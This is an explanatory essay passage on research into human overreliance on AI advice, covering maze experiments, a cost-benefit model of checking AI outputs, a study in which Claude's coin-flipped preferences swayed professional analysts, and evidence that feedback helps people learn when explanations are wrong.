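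In 2023, Helena Vasconcelos and her colleagues asked people to find the way out of mazes with help from a simulated AI that sometimes suggested the wrong exit. On an easy maze, a person can find the exit almost as quickly as she can check a suggestion, and explanations made little difference. A hard maze takes a long time to solve, but if the AI marks its route, anyone can follow the line and see whether it leads out. On the hard mazes, people who saw explanations accepted fewer wrong answers than people who saw only the suggested exit.

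Across five experiments with 731 people, overreliance also depended on how hard the explanation was to follow and how much money people could earn for a correct answer. Vasconcelos and colleagues conclude that people weigh the effort of checking the AI's answer against the benefit, and that some earlier explanations failed because they didn't make checking easier.

Their idea can be put as a simple calculation. A reader who wants to save time should check if

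q × d × L > c,

where q is the chance that the AI is wrong, d is the chance that checking would reveal the mistake, L is the time she would lose by accepting it and c is the time it takes to check. With a 20% chance of a mistake, a 70% chance of catching it and 30 minutes to put it right afterwards, checking saves 0.2 × 0.7 × 30, or 4.2 minutes on average. That is worth doing if it takes two minutes and not if it takes ten. An explanation that cuts c from ten minutes to two turns a reader who skips the check into one who performs it.

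The same calculation shows why people can end up checking a better AI less. If it is wrong only 2% of the time, checking saves 0.42 minutes on average, so even a two-minute check takes longer than it saves. Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* makes the related point that employers must pay people more to stay vigilant as mistakes become rare. Most readers who stop checking will save time, but they can miss a mistake that looks like ordinary output and does much more harm than losing 30 minutes of work.

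Some people also find checking more of a burden than others do. Research described by Harvard SEAS found that people differ in their "need for cognition", or how much they enjoy analytical thinking. Someone who likes puzzles may enjoy following the AI's route through a maze, while a colleague would rather avoid it.

An experiment by Ruth Cohen, Sarit Kraus, Lu Feng and Ayala Bloch suggests that the same type of explanation can be easy to check on one task and almost useless on another. On visual puzzles, written explanations made people more confident but no more accurate than the AI's answer alone did. On logic problems stated in words, people did best with explanations from a language model, which helped them more than explanations written by experts. Readers can compare a sentence in a logical argument directly with the premises, but to check a sentence about a picture, they have to look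 at the picture again and redo much of the work.

Cohen and colleagues' best-known finding is suggestive but not firm. People caught 16.2% of the AI's mistakes when it explained itself and 37.5% when it gave only its estimated chance of being right, as SmarterArticles' *When AI Should Not Explain Itself* (2026) reports. The researchers first presented this as a "Persuasion Paradox". In August 2026 they published a revision of the paper with a different title, in which the differences between the four kinds of help narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.055). Differences that large would turn up about one time in 18 even if all four worked equally well.

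### Experts and questions with no right answer

Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) describes a trial in which 50 professional analysts used Claude to analyse data and decide whether to recommend a policy. They faced four choices about method, each with two defensible options. A coin flip determined which option Claude would favour, and Claude made the best honest case it could for that option. The analysts didn't know about the coin flip.

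The analysts chose Claude's option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Claude's preference had a large effect even on analysts who had already taken a side, and many changed their minds to match it. In the full paper, *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin report that Claude's four randomly assigned preferences alone predicted 82% of the final recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common recommendation.

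This wasn't overreliance in the sense of the two-option example, because both options were defensible. The trial had no group that saw Claude's preference without its arguments, so it can't show how much the arguments contributed. An analyst who thought the options equally good might have gone along with any suggestion to save time.

Claude's reasons still influenced how the analysts explained their choices. When asked to justify those choices, 77% repeated Claude's points, sometimes almost word for word, and only 15% mentioned Claude in any of their answers. More than half considered the recommendation more their own than Claude's. A manager who asked one of these analysts for an independent view would have received Claude's argument presented as the analyst's own, with no sign that a different coin flip would probably have produced a different argument.

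People can also give an AI's agreement too much weight. Inside Telecom's *Stronger AI Can Make Human-AI Collab Worse* (2026) reports research at MIT in which people mistook repeated evidence for an independent second opinion. Suppose a scan leads a doctor to put the odds of a disease at 3 to 1, or 75%, and an AI given the same scan produces the same odds. If the doctor treats the AI's estimate as new evidence and multiplies the odds, she gets 9 to 1, or 90%, although both estimates rest on the same information.

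An explanation could prevent this mistake if it listed the evidence and she saw that it was the scan she had already considered. But it could also make things worse, because a page of reasons looks much more like a second opinion than a bare "75%" does. A list of sources would probably help her more here than an eloquent argument.

### What practice and feedback might add

Supporters of explanations can reply that these experiments test people who are new to the system. In the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled, a typical participant attended one session, judged about 30 cases without any practice and never learned which answers were right. A radiologist who uses the same system for a year has many more chances to learn when its explanations are wrong.

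For example, suppose the AI described earlier, which is right in 80 of 100 cases, mentions the type of X-ray machine in 20 of its explanations. It is wrong in 12 of those 20 cases, but in only 8 of the other 80. A reader who has seen the correct answers can learn to reject advice that mentions the machine and accept the rest. She would then get 84 cases right (72 + 12), four more than the AI, without learning anything new about medicine. To discover the pattern, she needs to see both the explanations and the correct answers.

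In *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the 74 papers behind Vaccaro and colleagues' results to look for signs of such learning. They separated experiments that told people the correct answer after each case from those that didn't. When people had explanations but no feedback, they and the AI together did worse than the better of the two alone, with an effect of −0.31. When people had both, the effect was +0.30. Without explanations, feedback made no clear difference.

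One would expect this pattern if people need feedback to learn how useful an explanation is. But only 10 of the 74 papers included any feedback, and none varied it at random, so the experiments with feedback may have differed in other ways. The 95% interval for explanations with feedback runs from −0.18 to 0.48, which means the person and the AI together may have done no better than the better of the two alone. The −0.31 also can't establish that explanations caused the loss, because it compares the pair with the better performer rather than with people who received the same advice unexplained.

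Berger and colleagues have better support for their claim that existing experiments may underestimate what people can learn. Most experiments report an average over all cases, which mixes participants' first attempts with their last. In the three studies with results for individual cases, people learned over time to side with a better-performing AI when they had useful information to learn from.

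Experience in the field, or even in machine learning, doesn't seem to ensure that people judge explanations well. In 2020 Harmanpreet Kaur and colleagues studied how machine-learning professionals used tools for explaining models. MIT Technology Review reports that the tools gave the professionals false confidence, even when the researchers had manipulated the output so that the explanations made no sense. A survey of about 200 professionals found similar confusion. Many were willing to use the tools' charts to decide whether to deploy a model, though they admitted they didn't understand the mathematics behind them.

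In *Research Shows Human-AI Shortcomings* (MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, 2025), the economist Alex Moehring describes disappointing results from giving AI to fact-checkers and radiologists. The Swedish screening trial had much better results, although it couldn't show whether the marks on the images helped radiologists judge the AI's risk ratings. The professionals in all these studies knew their work well, but that is different from having practice with a particular system's mistakes. Lane and colleagues also suggest that skill in working with AI is distinct from expertise in the subject.

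Practice can help people judge AI outputs only if they find out whether their judgments were right. A biopsy may show within weeks whether an AI was right to flag a mammogram, but a cancer that the AI missed may not be discovered for two years. Someone who screens health proposals will find out about some of the bad ones she let through but probably almost none of the good ones she rejected, so experience could make her more confident in the kind of rejection that GPT-4's rationales encouraged.

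A hospital with enough old cases could test the reply. It could randomly assign its doctors to four groups that practise for several weeks with AI explanations, with feedback giving the correct diagnosis after each case, with both, or with neither. It would then give all the doctors new cases without feedback and count how often they accepted right and wrong advice. If the doctors who had practised with both explanations and feedback caught more of the AI's mistakes than those who had practised with feedback alone, the explanations would be worth including.
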